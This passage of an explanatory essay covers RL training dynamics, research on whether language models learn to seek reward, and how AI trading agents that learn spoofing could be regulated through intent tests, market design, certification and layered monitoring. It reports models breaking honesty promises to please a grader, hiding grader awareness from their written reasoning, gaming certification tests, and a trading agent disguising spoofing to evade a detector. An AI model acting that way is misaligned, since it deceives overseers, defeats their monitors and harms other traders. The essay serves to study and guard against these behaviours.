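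*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on a simulated policy small enough to calculate everything exactly. The reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The trait had no effect on the reward, but the researchers made it more or less common among high-quality actions. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. The equation closely matched both changes.

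*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly a language model picks up such a behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts score on average Ā standard deviations above the mean of their group, then each batch of training increases the behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

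Suppose attempts with a needless final search succeed 60% of the time and the rest succeed 50%, because the model tends to add the search after it has found a good answer. The next table shows how the effect depends on how common the search is at the start.

| Share of attempts with the search (π) | Average advantage (Ā) | π · Ā |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.004 |

The common habit initially gains weight about eight times as fast as the less common one, although the search is equally useless in both cases. Beam's developers found that combining a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward predicted more accurately how it would change. A designer could use these two measurements to estimate which participation signals a reward is likely to inflate before starting a full training run.

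Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which separately measures each training pressure that makes a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it on several training setups and models. They aim to identify which pressure causes a bad trait so that developers can remove that pressure.

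### Do trained agents come to seek reward?

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards, which would make it more like a trader who reads the fee schedule. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same way as one that does what its developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

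The documents had to present two authorities as disagreeing because models otherwise assumed that they agreed. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

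| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without documents, the late version broke the promise about 87% of the time. It became much more honest after reading that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents claimed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

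Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, o3 chose the grader's preferred option more often as training went on. When the documents described conflicts between users, leadership and EU law, its choices changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points in the original and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

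The method measures how strongly a model responds to its beliefs about the grader. It can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. The o3 results also come from versions without safety training, so a released model might behave differently.

The effect may also not be general. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. This was one person's course project on a differently trained model, so it is better evidence that the effect depends on the model than that the o3 result was wrong.

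*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit that works in only one kind of task gets little reinforcement when training covers many kinds, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate however unlikely it is at first, if training is varied enough. Each tenfold fall in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward as only one of several aims that training could favour equally, and considers it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

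The distinction matters when a designer changes a reward. A model that makes extra calls out of habit will keep making them after the designer announces that they no longer count, until further training removes the habit. A reward-seeking model may stop as soon as it believes the announcement, then look for something else that counts.

### How would a legal test of intent apply?

US law defines spoofing by what a trader intended when placing an order. A program isn't a legal person, so a regulator would probably start with the people behind it. Someone who instructs an agent to mislead other traders has the required intent. Someone who rewards an agent only for profit, as Byrd did, and doesn't know that it has learned to spoof arguably lacks that intent. Recklessness isn't enough under CFTC guidance. If the operator discovers the spoofing and leaves the agent running, a court would have to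 decide whether knowing that the agent will cancel its orders counts as intending the cancellations.

A regulator could also examine what the agent's order was for. García Arenas's test is whether the agent's reward is higher when the order fills or when it doesn't. The method that Højmark and colleagues used suggests another test, in which one copy of the agent is told that other traders can see its orders and another copy is told that nobody can. An honest market maker would still post bids when nobody can see them, because it wants to buy. If the agent posts a large bid only when it believes other traders can see it, it is probably trying to influence them.

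But this experiment tests beliefs, so it can catch a sophisticated agent and miss a simple one whose victims lose just as much. Byrd's agent stored an estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation and had no separate belief about other traders that an experimenter could change. It would therefore post the same misleading bids in both conditions.

Reading the model's written reasoning is easier, but Højmark and colleagues warn that models can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. They cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

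An exchange or designer can decide what to pay for without judging intent. For example, the Oslo exchange's charge for excess messages applied regardless of why the trader sent them.

### Changing the rules of the market

In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue that making each agent well behaved may not be enough if the market rewards bad behaviour. They want designers to write a market's basic rules in a formal language, so that anyone can prove what the rules allow. Simulations can't replace such proofs because they only sample the many ways a market could develop.

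Inverso and colleagues give the speed race as one example. Most exchanges process orders one by one, so an agent can profit by reacting a fraction of a second before its rivals. A frequent batch auction collects the orders that arrive during a short interval and treats them as simultaneous. Being slightly faster then gains an agent much less, so agents have to compete on price. The researchers acknowledge that batching may make prices adjust less smoothly.

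A designer can prove that every trade respects the order of priority, but that proof doesn't rule out manipulation, which Inverso and colleagues concede depends on how agents respond to the rules. Kenny's trades on PHLX used order types that the exchange itself offered. A batch auction that displayed orders before the end of the interval would also let a trader post a large misleading order early and cancel it before the auction clears.

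Even so, the rules determine whether manipulation is profitable. The PHLX scheme ended when the exchange changed its pricing for customer orders, and nobody had to prove intent or reform the traders. This kind of remedy works equally well against a person, a reward-seeking model that understands the new rule, and a model whose further training includes the new payments. A model that has stopped learning may keep manipulating at a loss until its operator notices. Inverso and colleagues argue from theory and report no experiments, so they don't establish how much a redesigned market would improve the behaviour of AI agents.

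### Certifying agents before they trade

Another option is to admit only agents that pass a test. This takes less work than licensing people, because testing one agent covers every identical copy.

However, the test is itself a grader, so a reward-seeking agent could pass by doing whatever it thinks the examiner wants, then behave differently in the market. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 took a conflict between the user's preferences and the grader's to be a test and sided with the user. Testing agents one at a time could also miss the kind of coordination García Arenas observed between two learning market makers. *The Agentic Regulator* criticises one-time validation because it can't cover systems that keep learning after approval.

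A certifier could partly answer these objections by approving only a specific version of an agent, repeating the tests after every update and running several agents together. It could also change an agent's beliefs through training, as Højmark and colleagues did, instead of describing a scenario in the prompt, which the agent might recognise as a test. Even if the certificate were imperfect, the certifier could require a named operator to take responsibility for every copy, which would make fines possible again.

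### Supervising agents while they trade

*The Agentic Regulator*, which Byrd co-wrote, proposes continuous supervision in four layers:

- Software beside each model monitors its actions and can block them within milliseconds.
- Each firm combines the records of all its models and sets limits for them.
- Regulators run their own programs, including AI agents, to look for patterns across firms.
- Independent auditors check the system.

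Gu exploited the fact that each of his brokers saw only half of every trade. The third layer could address this weakness, but under the proposal, regulators' programs would receive anonymised and aggregated data to protect firms' confidentiality. If one broker reports that its customers sold 500 contracts and another reports that its customers bought 500, the totals don't show that the buyer and seller are the same person. As a safeguard, the programs would flag suspicious patterns for human investigators, who could reconstruct events from each firm's permanent logs, but this helps only if the totals look unusual enough to be flagged.

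Agents might also learn to evade their monitors, like the trading model that disguised its spoofing as market making. According to the proposal, that model eventually became an honest market maker when researchers trained it against a spoofing detector. In Byrd's own experiment, however, the traders who watched the order book still lost heavily after his detector had removed most of the recognisable spoofing.

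The proposal would run versions of both detectors alongside each model, across each firm, and perhaps at regulators, but Byrd and his co-authors didn't test these layers together. In both simulations, the researchers chose to train the trader against the detector. In a real market, the firm that owns the agent would make that choice, and a firm that profits from undetected spoofing would have little reason to train it that way unless a regulator required it.
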